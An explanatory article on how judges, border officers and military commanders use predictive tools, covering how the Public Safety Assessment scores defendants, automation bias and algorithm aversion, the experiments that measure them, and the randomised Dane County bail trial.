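# How people use predictive tools in legal, military and counter-terrorism decisions: automation bias and opacity

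## What does it mean to decide with a predictive tool?

A predictive tool is any system that turns data into an estimate about a person, an object or an event. Courts, border agencies and armed forces give these estimates to people who must then make a decision.

A judge, for instance, must decide whether a man police arrested last night goes home to await trial. The file contains the charge, the officer's account of the arrest and a risk score of 5 out of 6. A border officer scans a passport and sees a watch-list flag beside the traveller's name, with no reason attached, while a queue builds. A commander receives coordinates, a drone image with a box around one vehicle, and a recommendation to strike within minutes.

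In all three situations the software is a decision support system, which gives a person information, predictions or recommendations but leaves the final decision to them. If a person must approve the decision before it takes effect, there is a human in the loop. The hope is that this person will catch the software's mistakes, but how often people do so seems to vary a good deal by setting. Studies find that judges often depart from risk scores and that the scores have little effect on outcomes, while reports from recent wars describe officers approving targets in a hurry.

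### From a record to a decision

Bail is a good example because most of the steps are public. At a first hearing, a US judge decides whether to release the arrested person while the case is pending, and on what conditions. According to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), judges ordinarily consider the risks that the person will miss court or commit a new offence, and the general consensus is that people who have not yet been found guilty should stay out of jail unless those risks are high. Dozens of US jurisdictions give judges the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) to help them decide. The PSA is a risk assessment instrument, a tool that scores how likely a defendant or offender is to miss court or reoffend.

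Suppose police arrest a 21-year-old for shoplifting. He has another charge pending, one earlier misdemeanour (minor offence) conviction and one missed court date from last year. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) sets out how to score his risk. For the risk of missing court, he gets 1 point for the pending charge, 1 for the conviction and 2 for the missed date. These 4 points convert to a score of 4 on a six-point scale. For the risk of a new arrest, he gets 2 points for his age, 3 for the pending charge, 1 for the conviction and 1 for the missed date. These 7 points convert to a score of 5. His separate tally for violence is 2, below the 4 needed for a violence flag.

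Anyone could do this sum by hand, but it depends on several choices people made earlier. Police and courts created the records. The developers drew on about 750,000 past cases, picked nine factors and chose to predict new arrests, which are only a rough stand-in for new crimes because many crimes never reach the police. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk assessment in criminal courts, reports that the weights appear to come from logistic regression, a standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, with the results rounded to whole numbers for easy scoring.

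A score of 5 means little until someone attaches a probability to it. In California, the *Sample Release Matrix, using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA)*, from the Superior Court of Calaveras County and the Calaveras County Probation Department, gives a person with that score a 55% chance of staying free of arrest. It gives a person with the shoplifting suspect's other score a 73% chance of appearing in court. These are frequencies in groups, and nobody knows whether the suspect is among the 55% who stay free of arrest or the 45% who don't. The percentages also don't transfer well to other places. The Calaveras matrix gives people with the worst attendance score a 65% chance of appearing in court, but *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* (Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg, 2025) examined 10,872 felony cases from two New Mexico districts and found that only 48.5% of defendants with the worst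 score appeared.

Somebody then has to divide the scale into categories. For the PSA, a local team of judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and other officials does this. The *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* from APPR, the project that supports the tool, lets them choose everything from the release level in each box of the grid to the box's colour. In Calaveras the shoplifting suspect is placed in Level 2 of 3, "moderate", and has to check in by phone. Under the City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model*, the same scores put him in Risk Level 4 of 5, with intensive supervision, which means two meetings in person and two phone calls a month. Statistics can't settle which place is right. A lower threshold produces more false positives, cases that the tool flags although the predicted thing is absent, and a higher one misses more of the people who do go on to offend.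 Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the choice between these errors normative, which seems right.

The judge comes last and mostly sees the end of this chain, which is two numbers, a level and perhaps a colour. The APPR guide lists other facts for judges to consider, such as the severity of the charge, what lawyers and victims tell them, and whether the person has a job or a home. Judges need these facts because someone with a clean record scores very low on the PSA even when facing a first-degree violent charge.

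Even a perfect forecast would not determine what a judge should do. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Triage Score* that a risk score estimates what will happen if the court does not intervene, but not whether intervening would help. Some defendants would stay out of trouble with or without cash bail, and some would offend either way. Cash bail would keep others from offending, but would push a few into offending who otherwise would not have. It could therefore stop one high-scoring defendant from offending and make no difference to another with the same score.

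A flag can also mislead when the tool works as intended. NACDL's *Making Sense of Pretrial Risk Assessments*, from the US association of criminal defence lawyers, reports that only 8.6 to 11% of people the PSA flagged for violence were rearrested on a violent charge within six months of release. By that measure, about nine in ten flags were false positives. Much of this comes from the base rate, which is how common the predicted outcome is among the people screened. The problem is far worse when the tool is looking for something as rare as a terrorist among air travellers.

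Watch-lists and targeting software involve the same series of decisions, made by different people. An agency sets the criteria for the list and how closely a name must match to be flagged. Engineers choose the images used to train a model and the confidence level at which it marks an object as a vehicle. The officer or commander may know none of this. A tool is opaque when a user, an affected person or a court cannot find out how it produced an output, whether because of secrecy, trade secrets or technical complexity. The PSA has low opacity because its points are public. US courts also use COMPAS, a commercial instrument. Its owner provides limited documentation, and outside researchers have had to reconstruct its method.

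### Following too much, following too little

An override is a human decision that departs from the tool's recommendation. It may free a traveller who was flagged by mistake or let through someone who was flagged correctly, so we can't judge the quality of overrides by counting them. Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) uses a stricter definition, which requires people to be able to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. A person who accepts every output of a very accurate tool will do well on average but won't meet this standard, because they are complying without making that distinction.

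Automation bias is giving a machine's output more weight than its reliability warrants, instead of checking for oneself. It can lead to two kinds of error. An error of commission is acting on wrong machine advice, as when the border officer detains a traveller on a mistaken flag although the date of birth plainly doesn't match. An error of omission is failing to act because the machine raised no alert, as when the officer sees no flag and lets through a passport with visible signs of tampering.

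Automation complacency, a closely related problem, means monitoring an automated system less than its reliability warrants, as when an analyst stops looking at the raw drone video because the software has marked vehicles correctly for weeks. Some psychologists would treat complacency and automation bias as one concept, since in both, people's attention has moved away from the evidence. Separating them is still useful, because automation bias concerns how much weight people give an output rather than how closely they monitor the system.

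Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, is rejecting machine advice that is at least as good as the alternative. A judge who rejects an unreliable score is showing good sense, not algorithm aversion. Nobody can diagnose over-trust or under-trust without knowing how reliable the tool is and how well the person would do without it.

Automation bias is easy to confuse with anchoring, in which the first value people see influences their later judgements, whatever its source. Experiments have found anchoring among jurors and professional judges in decisions that involved no software. A judge who hears a prosecutor ask for $50,000 bail and settles on $40,000 may have anchored on the request, and a score of 5 at the top of a file could have the same effect. But anchoring does not require people to believe the source is reliable, and it can affect someone who goes on to check everything,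 whereas in automation bias people rely on the tool's output instead of checking. A tool that gives no warning also gives no value to anchor on, so anchoring cannot explain a typical error of omission. One way to separate the two in an experiment is to give some people a number from a tool and others the same number from a colleague. If the tool's number has more influence, something other than anchoring explains the difference, but it is a bias only if the extra influence exceeds what the tool's track record justifies.

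### What the human adds

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi offer a simple model of what judge and tool each have to work with. Call the outcome Y, say a new arrest. The tool computes its prediction from recorded data X, such as age, charges and criminal history:

Ŷ(tool) = f(X)

The judge has X as well, but also unrecorded facts U, such as signs of remorse or a gang tattoo, and noise ε, meaning cues that carry little or no information, such as the defendant's demeanour or the judge's own tiredness:

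Ŷ(human) = g(X, U, ε)

U is the reason to let people override the tool, but ε makes those overrides risky, and a judge may have no good way of telling the two apart. A defendant's flat voice, for example, might be a sign of indifference or might come from a sleepless night in a cell. People are also less consistent than f, which treats the same facts the same way every time.

The decision D comes next. It is a separate step, so people can override a tool without disagreeing with its prediction. A judge may fully accept the tool's forecast and still depart from its recommendation, because sentencing also serves aims such as deterrence and retribution. A commander may agree that the vehicle is a rocket launcher and hold fire because there are houses beside it.

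Dyevre and Shahvaroughi separate three easily confused questions: whether the tool is accurate, whether it is more accurate than the human, and whether the human decides better with it than without it. A yes to one does not guarantee a yes to the next. They compare the sequence to testing a new drug, which has to pass basic safety tests, then a comparison with current practice, then a large trial of its effect on patients.

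A tool's accuracy rate can be misleading. If fewer than 5% of defendants reoffend, a tool that never predicts reoffending is right more than 95% of the time but useless. Researchers therefore often report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen person with the predicted outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. One systematic review of six pretrial instruments, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73, so these tools predict better than chance but far from perfectly.

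Comparing the tool's forecasts with a judge's is harder, because courts never learn what jailed defendants would have done if released. Courts also record only the judge's decision, not the forecast behind it, and the decision reflects the judge's other aims as well. The cleanest evidence on whether people decide better with the tool comes from experiments that show its output to judges in randomly chosen cases and withhold it in the rest.

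### When the pair beats the tool

Some arithmetic helps here. Let a be the tool's accuracy. Let r be the share of its correct advice after which the human ends up right, and c the share of its wrong advice that the human catches and corrects. Then:

Team accuracy = a·r + (1 − a)·c

Suppose the tool is right in 90% of cases, and the human decides correctly in 95% of the cases where the tool is right. Out of 1,000 cases, the tool gets 900 right, but the human gets 45 of those wrong. For the two together to be right more often than the tool alone, the human must correct more than 45% of the tool's 100 errors.

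| Share of the tool's errors the human catches | Correct decisions per 1,000 | Compared with the tool alone (900) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 855 | 45 fewer |
| 20% | 875 | 25 fewer |
| 45% | 900 | equal |
| 80% | 935 | 35 more |

The human and the tool together outperform the tool alone only if c, the share of the tool's errors that the human corrects, is greater than a(1 − r)/(1 − a), where a is the tool's accuracy and r is the share of its correct recommendations that the human accepts. If r is still 95% and the tool is right 70% of the time, correcting 12% of its errors is enough. If the tool is right 99% of the time, even correcting every error is not enough, because in 1,000 cases the human spoils about 50 good recommendations and has only 10 bad ones to fix. Careless overriding does more total harm as the tool improves, because there are more correct recommendations to spoil.

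A human working with the tool can be less accurate than the tool alone and still more accurate than the human alone. If the human alone would have been right 80% of the time, the pair that catches a fifth of the errors, at 87.5%, is a clear improvement. Which comparison matters depends on whether anyone would let the software decide alone. The formula also counts all errors as equally bad and requires each case to have a right answer that somebody could later check, which fits identifying a vehicle better than deciding bail. The 90% figure is illustrative and doesn't describe any actual court instrument.

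### Why agreement proves little

The rate at which people's decisions match a tool's advice is easy to measure, but a high rate alone doesn't show that people are deferring blindly or that the tool is helping. Suppose again that the tool is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, and that the human follows its advice in 900. All 1,000 decisions are correct if the 100 rejections all fall on wrong advice, but only 800 are correct if they all fall on right advice. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) describes a less accurate tool, which is right 66.7% of the time. People who follow its advice 66.7% of the time can make anywhere from 33.3% to 100% of their decisions correctly.

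A judge may also agree with a tool by coincidence. In a randomised trial in four Utah counties, Imai and colleagues compared judges' decisions with the PSA's recommendation on whether to release people without cash bail. Their figures imply that judges matched the recommendation in about 48% of cases when they saw it and about 42% when they did not, so most of the agreement would have occurred anyway.

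*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) holds that nobody can infer reliance from cases where a person's first judgement already matches the tool's advice. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) similarly defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the tool's recommendation given that it differs from their own judgement. It then divides the loss from poor decisions into the part that comes from following the tool too often or too rarely overall and the part that comes from following it at a sensible rate but in the wrong cases. The two problems may need different remedies. A person who is mistaken about the tool's accuracy may only need to learn the true figure, while a person who cannot tell its good advice from its bad needs help with individual cases.

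Excessive reliance is also easier to detect when it is known whether the advice was right. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists signs of it, including an acceptance rate above the tool's accuracy, or a higher acceptance rate for wrong suggestions than for right ones. Experimenters can check for these signs in a laboratory because they know the answers and can record a participant's first judgement before showing the advice. But laboratory experiments are less realistic: 20 of the 22 that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices. Courts have the experts but no record of what a judge would have done without the score. A randomised trial can show how decisions differ without the score across groups of cases, but not what a judge would have decided in a single case.

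Judges can follow a tool's recommendations most of the time without any benefit. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that in the first field trial of the PSA, judges followed its recommendations 70% of the time, and their rates of false positives and false negatives did not differ significantly from those of judges without it. Low agreement is just as hard to interpret. When the Utah judges departed from the tool, they mostly set cash bail where it recommended release. That could reflect distrust of the score, facts in the police affidavit that the score leaves out, or a stricter view of what bail is for.

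## Why do people follow wrong machine advice, or reject right advice?

Psychologists studied this question long before most courts had risk scores, because factories and cockpits were automated first. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge argued that engineers automate whatever they can in an industrial plant and leave the rest to the operator, who mainly watches the machine and takes over when it fails. People do both jobs badly, because they can't stay attentive for hours when almost nothing happens, and they lose emergency skills they rarely practise. Bainbridge also pointed out that if a plant uses a computer because it decides better than the operator, the operator has no obvious way to tell when one of its decisions is wrong. The same problem applies to risk scores and target recommendations.

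### The flight simulator experiments

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 test by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues. Pilots in a simulator faced an engine fire, and an automated checklist wrongly advised them to shut down the engine that was not burning. The cockpit instruments contradicted this advice, but 75% of the pilots followed it. Only 25% made the same mistake with a traditional checklist.

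In the best-known experiment, reported in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), people did the same task with or without an aid. According to *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, 80 students each flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They used a joystick to stay aligned with a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges, and pressed a button whenever they passed a waypoint or a gauge went into the red. There were 100 such events. Half the students had an aid that announced events and recommended a response, but it missed six events and gave wrong instructions on another six. These students knew that the aid could fail and that the map and gauges were always right.

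| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the 6 the aid failed to announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 | none given |
| Correct responses to the 88 events the aid got right | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid missed many events that students without it hardly ever missed. They also followed about two-thirds of the aid's wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of the students followed all six. The abstract of the published paper emphasizes that people without the aid did better. That was true for the events where the aid failed, but over all 100 events the students with the aid did better by about five. Whether that gain justifies the added errors depends on how much harm the errors do, and missing a gauge in a simulator is harmless.

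The aid alone was right 88% of the time, and the students who used it were barely more accurate. They responded correctly to 94% of the events it got right and caught 47% of its errors. Because they sometimes responded wrongly when the aid was right, they needed to catch about 41% of its errors to match its accuracy.

On average, these students underrated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. Those who felt more strongly that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map tended to follow more wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.66). In a further experiment with 144 students, Skitka found that two-person crews made about as many errors of both types as people working alone, although the second crew member was there partly to help with monitoring.

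### Where attention goes

The students' joystick task never paused, so every glance at a gauge took attention away from it. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, centre their explanation on attention. They found that complacency arises when people have several tasks competing for it. People check the automated task less often, and usually nothing goes wrong, because the machine usually works. The longer this continues, the less necessary checking seems, until someone notices a failure and starts watching again. Parasuraman and Manzey, like some other psychologists, see complacency and automation bias as overlapping.

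People may look at evidence without taking it in. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell and colleagues, 2017) discusses experiments in which people opened information that showed the machine was wrong and followed its advice anyway. Researchers call this "looking but not seeing". So a log showing that an officer opened the file before approving a recommendation is weak evidence that the officer checked the recommendation.

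People can also read too much into the absence of a warning. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right not to be subject to automated decision-making* describes a study of doctors who read mammograms with software that marked suspicious areas. When a scan was ambiguous and the software had marked nothing, some doctors took this as reassurance and did not call the patient back. Their inference has some basis, because if the software finds most tumours, an unmarked scan is less likely to contain one. Alberdi (2009) argues that much of what looks like complacency may come from complex judgements under uncertainty, which vary with the case, the person's skill and the tool's design.

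### Why each failure of a better tool is harder to catch

Lyell and colleagues warn that making a tool more accurate has a side effect. Highly accurate automation is known to increase automation bias, so people are less likely to notice when the tool does fail.

One reason is that checking stops paying. Suppose it takes an officer five minutes to check a recommendation, and that a check always exposes a mistake. If the tool is wrong once in 10 cases, the officer finds a mistake for every 50 minutes of checking. If it is wrong once in 1,000 cases, each mistake takes about 83 hours to find. More generally, a check is worth making when

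p × d × L > k

where p is the chance that the recommendation is wrong, d the chance that a check would reveal it, L the harm an uncaught mistake would do, and k the cost of the check. If the mistake would kill a family, L is so large that checking is worthwhile even when p is tiny. But the officer pays k in every case and may never find out about L. A wrongly detained defendant goes back to a cell, and the judge moves on to the next file. From where the judge sits, a long run of checks that turn up nothing looks like wasted time.

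Skills also fade without practice. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI fell by 6% after three months of working with AI support. This loss makes clinicians less able to catch the software's errors (d gets smaller) just as those errors become rarer.

If people check a tool less as it becomes more accurate, a large improvement can still reduce the number of mistakes that get through, but a small one may increase it. Suppose a tool handles 1,000 cases and is right in 90% of them, and people catch 60 of its 100 mistakes, so 40 get through. If a new version is right in 99% of cases, at most 10 mistakes can get through, even if people stop checking. But if the new version is right in only 93% of cases and people catch just 40% of its 70 mistakes, 42 get through. These figures are invented,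 but they show that an agency can't judge an upgrade by the tool's accuracy alone.

### The price of a check

For years, most researchers thought of automation bias as a problem of multitasking. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed the experiments and found that it also occurred in single tasks when verification was complex, typically in diagnosis rather than monitoring. An officer can check a date of birth on a watch-list entry against a passport in seconds, but checking a claim that a man's phone records resemble a courier's might take days, if the officer can see the records at all. Lyell and Coiera also found that the research was fragmented and that few studies had tested whether people made significantly more errors with the aid than a control group made without it.

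Lyell and colleagues gave 120 final-year medical students a simulated prescribing system, with or without automated warnings. Jovchevski and colleagues report that in the simpler cases, incorrect advice raised errors of omission by 33.3% and errors of commission by 65.8%, compared with no advice. One explanation for the errors of commission was that the students looked up less of the information that would have exposed the mistake.

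Workload and time pressure make it even harder to check a machine's advice. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) reviewed studies from several fields, with a focus on healthcare, and identified workload, task complexity and time constraints as factors that influence the bias. It also noted that most research finds people perform better overall with decision support. Rosbach and colleagues (2025) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, with and without AI and with and without time pressure. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, time pressure did not make the experts abandon correct judgements for wrong advice more often, but when they did follow wrong advice under time pressure, their estimates were much further off.

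*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest recent experiment on the effort of correcting a machine. The researchers asked 2,784 people recruited online to check greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. Each person saw ten tables, each with a figure presented as AI-generated, and had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers had actually written the figures themselves to control the errors. They randomly varied whether people who rejected a figure had to type in the right one, whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong, and whether the top 10% would earn a small bonus.

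When people had to type in the right figure to correct an AI, they rejected fewer of its figures and let more errors through. Bengio and colleagues cite this as evidence of automation bias, and it suggests that even a little extra work discourages people from correcting a machine. But accuracy did not fall, because the same people also rejected fewer figures that were right.

In this experiment, seeing three wrong figures in a row at the start made no meaningful difference to how people judged the remaining seven, although Bengio and colleagues write that early experience with a system strongly shapes later behaviour. The bonus made no difference either. How hard an error was to spot did matter. People caught 82% of simple mistakes such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures copied from the wrong part of the table, but only 31% of errors that took an understanding of the reporting rules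 to recognise. They spent about as long on wrong figures as on right ones, which suggests that the hard errors didn't prompt them to slow down.

Beck and colleagues also found that people with a more negative view of AI were more accurate. But four of the seven figures that counted were wrong, and when most of the advice is bad, almost any inclination to reject it will help. These sceptics also rejected more correct figures, so with a tool that is right nine times in ten, they could easily make more errors than they avoid. The finding is therefore a weak reason for institutions to recruit sceptics. The researchers also measured attitudes for only 1,230 of the participants, and they could not assign attitudes at random as they could the other factors.

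### Not checking, or deferring

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish two kinds of automation bias. In weak automation bias, a person follows the machine's advice, or takes the absence of an alert as a sign that nothing is wrong, without consulting accessible evidence to the contrary. An example is a border officer who detains a wrongly flagged traveller without opening the file. In strong automation bias, the person considers that evidence and follows the machine anyway, as when an officer reads the file, sees that the flag is probably wrong and still detains the traveller. Both officers make an error of commission, but the first is negligent, while the second defers to the machine as the better judge. Jovchevski and colleagues consider this deference a failure to exercise the judgement that the job requires.

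By "accessible" they mean evidence that someone with the right training could recognise as contradictory with reasonable effort. If an officer has too many cases to check, following a wrong recommendation isn't automation bias by their definition. The fault lies with whoever set the workload. This limit seems sensible, since otherwise an institution could make checking impossible and then blame its staff for not doing it.

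Jovchevski and colleagues use the pathology experiment as their main example of strong bias, because the experts made their own estimates as well as seeing the AI's. In 67 of 560 AI-assisted estimates, the experts adopted a recommendation that contradicted their own assessment. The switch improved the estimate 29 times and replaced a correct assessment with a wrong one 38 times. Jovchevski and colleagues count only those 38 cases, about 7% of the AI-assisted estimates, as bias.

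Jovchevski and colleagues argue that over-trust depends on whether the machine deserves the trust, whatever the person's confidence. This is a reply to the possible objection that these experts were simply unsure of themselves, so it was rational to defer to a machine that had usually been right. They imagine a loan officer who thinks, without much confidence, that an applicant with an irregular income is creditworthy. The scoring tool labels the applicant high-risk. The officer knows that the tool's data contained too few people with this kind of income, but defers to it because it is usually right.

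The loan officer is a convincing case of automation bias, because he has a specific reason to distrust the tool on this applicant and ignores that reason. The pathologists' case is less clear. Good advice is sometimes wrong, so counting only the switches that turned out badly would sometimes make sensible deference look like bias. To show that the experts trusted the AI too much, one would also need to know how often they kept their own estimate when the AI disagreed, and how that turned out. The figures do show that the experts were poor at choosing when to switch.

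Klingbeil and colleagues (2024) provide a cleaner example. Players in their game looked at another player's record and judged whether that person would cooperate. Among those who thought cooperation very unlikely, 6% cooperated without advice, and 44% did when advice labelled as coming from an AI encouraged them to. Advice labelled as coming from an expert had no significant effect. Anchoring alone can't explain the difference between the two labels. But the players had no track record by which to judge the AI, so the experiment can't show how much trust was warranted.

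People may also defer to a tool they don't trust. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom did not consider tools such as COMPAS particularly reliable but preferred to use them because doing so lowered the personal and professional risk of their decisions. If someone a judge released commits a murder, the judge can point to a low score but would have to explain going against a high one. This is self-protection rather than automation bias, so better information about the tool's accuracy would do little to change it.

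### Rejecting good advice

People often expect a great deal of machines at first. In experiments cited by Jovchevski and colleagues, Dzindolet and colleagues (2002) found that most participants expected an automated aid to outperform a human one by a wide margin, so the automated aid could easily disappoint them.

In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey tested how people respond to seeing a statistical model make mistakes. Participants made forecasts, such as how well business school applicants would do as students, and chose whether to stake their pay on the model's forecasts or a human's. People who had watched the model make forecasts, and had therefore seen its mistakes, chose it less often than people who had not, even when they had seen it do better than the human. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same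 mistake. This seems to be partly because people think humans can learn from their mistakes and models can't.

In the flight simulator, by contrast, students went on following an aid that they knew to be fallible. Feedback probably explains the difference. Dietvorst and colleagues showed people the outcomes, so they could see every bad forecast. A person who accepts wrong advice without checking it usually doesn't find out that it was wrong. People can therefore continue to over-trust a tool when its errors stay hidden, and a few conspicuous errors may be enough to turn them against a good one.

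Judges and border officers see only some of a tool's errors. Judges find out when a man they released on a low score is arrested again, but never when a man they jailed on a high score would have stayed out of trouble. If they react as Dietvorst's participants did, they should come to distrust recommendations to release people more than recommendations to detain them. The pattern may be reversed at borders, where officers keep meeting flagged travellers who turn out to be harmless and hardly ever hear about someone the list missed. None of the experiments described here tested these predictions, though they fit the overrides in Utah, where judges mostly departed from the tool by being stricter.

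Explanations can also lead people to trust a tool more than its performance justifies. Dzindolet and colleagues told participants that an automated aid had made twice as many errors as they had. Telling them why the aid might err still increased their trust in it.

People may also trust a tool only when its advice matches what they already believe. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc call this selective adherence. They tested it in the Netherlands in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2022), giving participants a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, alongside warning signs from other sources. In the first experiment, with 605 people, participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. The second, with 904 people, gave the same result, but participants were more likely to follow advice that matched stereotypes about a group,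 whether it came from the algorithm or the expert.

The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, again found no extra deference to the algorithm, and this time no selective adherence either. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that officials had become more alert after a recent scandal, in which Dutch authorities looked for childcare benefits fraud using an algorithm with discriminatory results. That explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result. A simpler possibility is that the effect is weak or that trained officials are less prone to it. If selective adherence does occur in practice, it is a serious problem for any tool that relies on human discretion as a safeguard. Officials could follow high scores for people from one group and override them for people from another, making the final decisions discriminatory even if the scores were not.

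### From crowd workers to judges and officers

Many recent experiments use people recruited online for short paid tasks. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, found that only 12 of the 41 papers they reviewed had tested a system on the experts it was meant for. Nine studies found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine gave crowd workers tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Two others used people with relevant training but gave them work unlike their own. The evidence of bias was much weaker when experts did a task that matched their real job, as they did in all four studies that found no bias.

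Ziadeh and Knoche think that much of the bias in earlier studies could come from participants who had no incentive to review the advice properly. The pattern across studies fits this explanation, but the studies used different tools and tasks, and none randomly assigned expertise. The emissions experiment also gives some reason to doubt it. Its crowd workers spent close to a minute on each table, and offering them a bonus didn't make them more accurate. Beck and colleagues take this as a sign that the workers were already trying and that the difficulty of the task limited their accuracy.

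Wrong advice can also mislead experts in their own field. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced radiologists rated only 19.8% of mammograms correctly, compared with 79.7% when it was right. The most experienced did much better on the misleading cases, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Experience does not always help, however. Jovchevski and colleagues mention a 1998 study in which experienced pilots made more errors of omission than inexperienced ones.

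Skill at the particular judgement and the ability to check the evidence in the time available matter more than a professional title in guarding against automation bias. Judges know the law and, unlike crowd workers, have lawyers on both sides pointing out what the score leaves out, so error rates from crowd workers should not be applied to a courtroom. But judges may have little expertise in forecasting arrests, because they get so little feedback. Most of the studies in Ziadeh and Knoche's survey that found automation bias also involved predicting the future, as a bail decision does.

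An analyst looking at a drone image with a box around one vehicle is more like the radiologists. The evidence is on the screen, the task is part of the analyst's own job, and someone with the right training could in principle see that the box is wrong. The radiologists' results therefore give some idea of how strongly a confident mark can sway an analyst's judgement. They don't show how often this happens in the field, because the AI was simulated and was wrong in 30% of the later cases. That estimate has to come from military experiments.

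## Do risk scores change what judges decide?

Some American courts have used risk scores since the early 2000s, so researchers can study real decisions instead of volunteers' choices. The results look contradictory. One judge in Wisconsin did better than the tool, while most judges in a large eastern city did worse than the tool used there. Two studies of Virginia differ on whether a score kept people out of jail. Much of the conflict arises because the studies made different comparisons.

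### How well the scores predict

The best-known instruments are the PSA and COMPAS, the second of which Eric Loomis, a Wisconsin defendant, challenged in his state's supreme court. COMPAS appears to work much like a checklist, as the PSA does. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that attempts to reconstruct it suggest something close to a simple additive score. The Pennsylvania parole board was the only court or parole system they found using advanced machine learning. More complex methods may add little, because the inputs are a few facts such as age, pending charges and past convictions.

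The AUCs of 0.64 to 0.73 for pretrial tools mean that a tool gives a higher risk score to a defendant who later missed court or was arrested again than to one who did neither about 64 to 73% of the time. A review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite found AUCs of 0.57 to 0.75 for sentencing tools in studies with more than 500 people.

The AUC measures only how well a tool ranks people. A tool could rank everyone correctly and still overstate everyone's risk, and a judge who took its percentages literally would jail too many people. Researchers check for this by measuring calibration. If a tool is well calibrated, about 10% of the people with a predicted risk of 10% reoffend. Very few validation studies report calibration.

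A tool can also be equally accurate for two groups by one measure and unequal by another. Suppose that in each of two groups, 60% of the people a tool flags go on to reoffend, and the tool flags 60% of those who reoffend. In a group of 1,000 where 500 reoffend, it wrongly flags 200 of the 500 who do not, or 40%. In a group of 1,000 where 250 reoffend, it wrongly flags 100 of the 750 who do not, or 13%. When base rates differ, no imperfect tool can equalise all of these rates at once. A review of 11 studies found that pretrial tools predicted about equally well across racial groups, though three studies reported worse predictions for defendants of colour. The review relied mostly on the first kind of measure.

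### The Dane County trial

Dane County, Wisconsin, held the first randomised field trial of a risk score's effect on judges, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* describes how a court clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived. Staff gave the judge a printout in even-numbered cases but not in odd-numbered ones. The printout contained the PSA scores, the facts behind them and a recommendation. Prosecutors could not steer a case into either group, because only the clerk knew the upcoming numbers. In both groups, the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and lawyers sometimes added details about the defendant's job, family or record.

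In each case, the judge chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which is a signed promise to return to court. The main analysis, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025), covers 1,891 first arrests, around 40% of the cases in the trial. The table uses counts from an earlier version of the paper, published in 2024.

| | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
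|---|---|---|
| Cash bail when the PSA recommended it | 43.3% (149 of 344) | 51.6% (173 of 335) |
| Cash bail when the PSA recommended a signature bond | 14.9% (89 of 599) | 11.4% (70 of 613) |
| Cash bail in all cases | 25.2% (238 of 943) | 25.6% (243 of 948) |
| Decisions that matched the PSA | 69.9% | 75.5% |

Seeing the printout made the judge more likely to follow the recommendation, whether it was for or against cash bail. The two shifts cancelled out, so the score's influence did not show in how often the judge set cash bail overall. The counts show that the judge agreed with the recommendation 70% of the time without seeing it, a figure that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi misreport as how often judges followed the PSA when they had it. Seeing the recommendation raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, more than chance would easily explain and close to the rise of about six points in the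 Utah trial.

A single judge made all of these decisions, according to Harvard Gazette's *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), although the papers sometimes refer to "judges". More cases would describe this judge's behaviour more precisely, but they could not show how another judge would react to the same printout. Because the same judge decided both groups of cases, months of seeing scores in half of them might also have led the judge to assess the other half in the way the PSA does, which would make the printout's effect look smaller than it was. The researchers checked for influence from one case to the next and found no sign of it.

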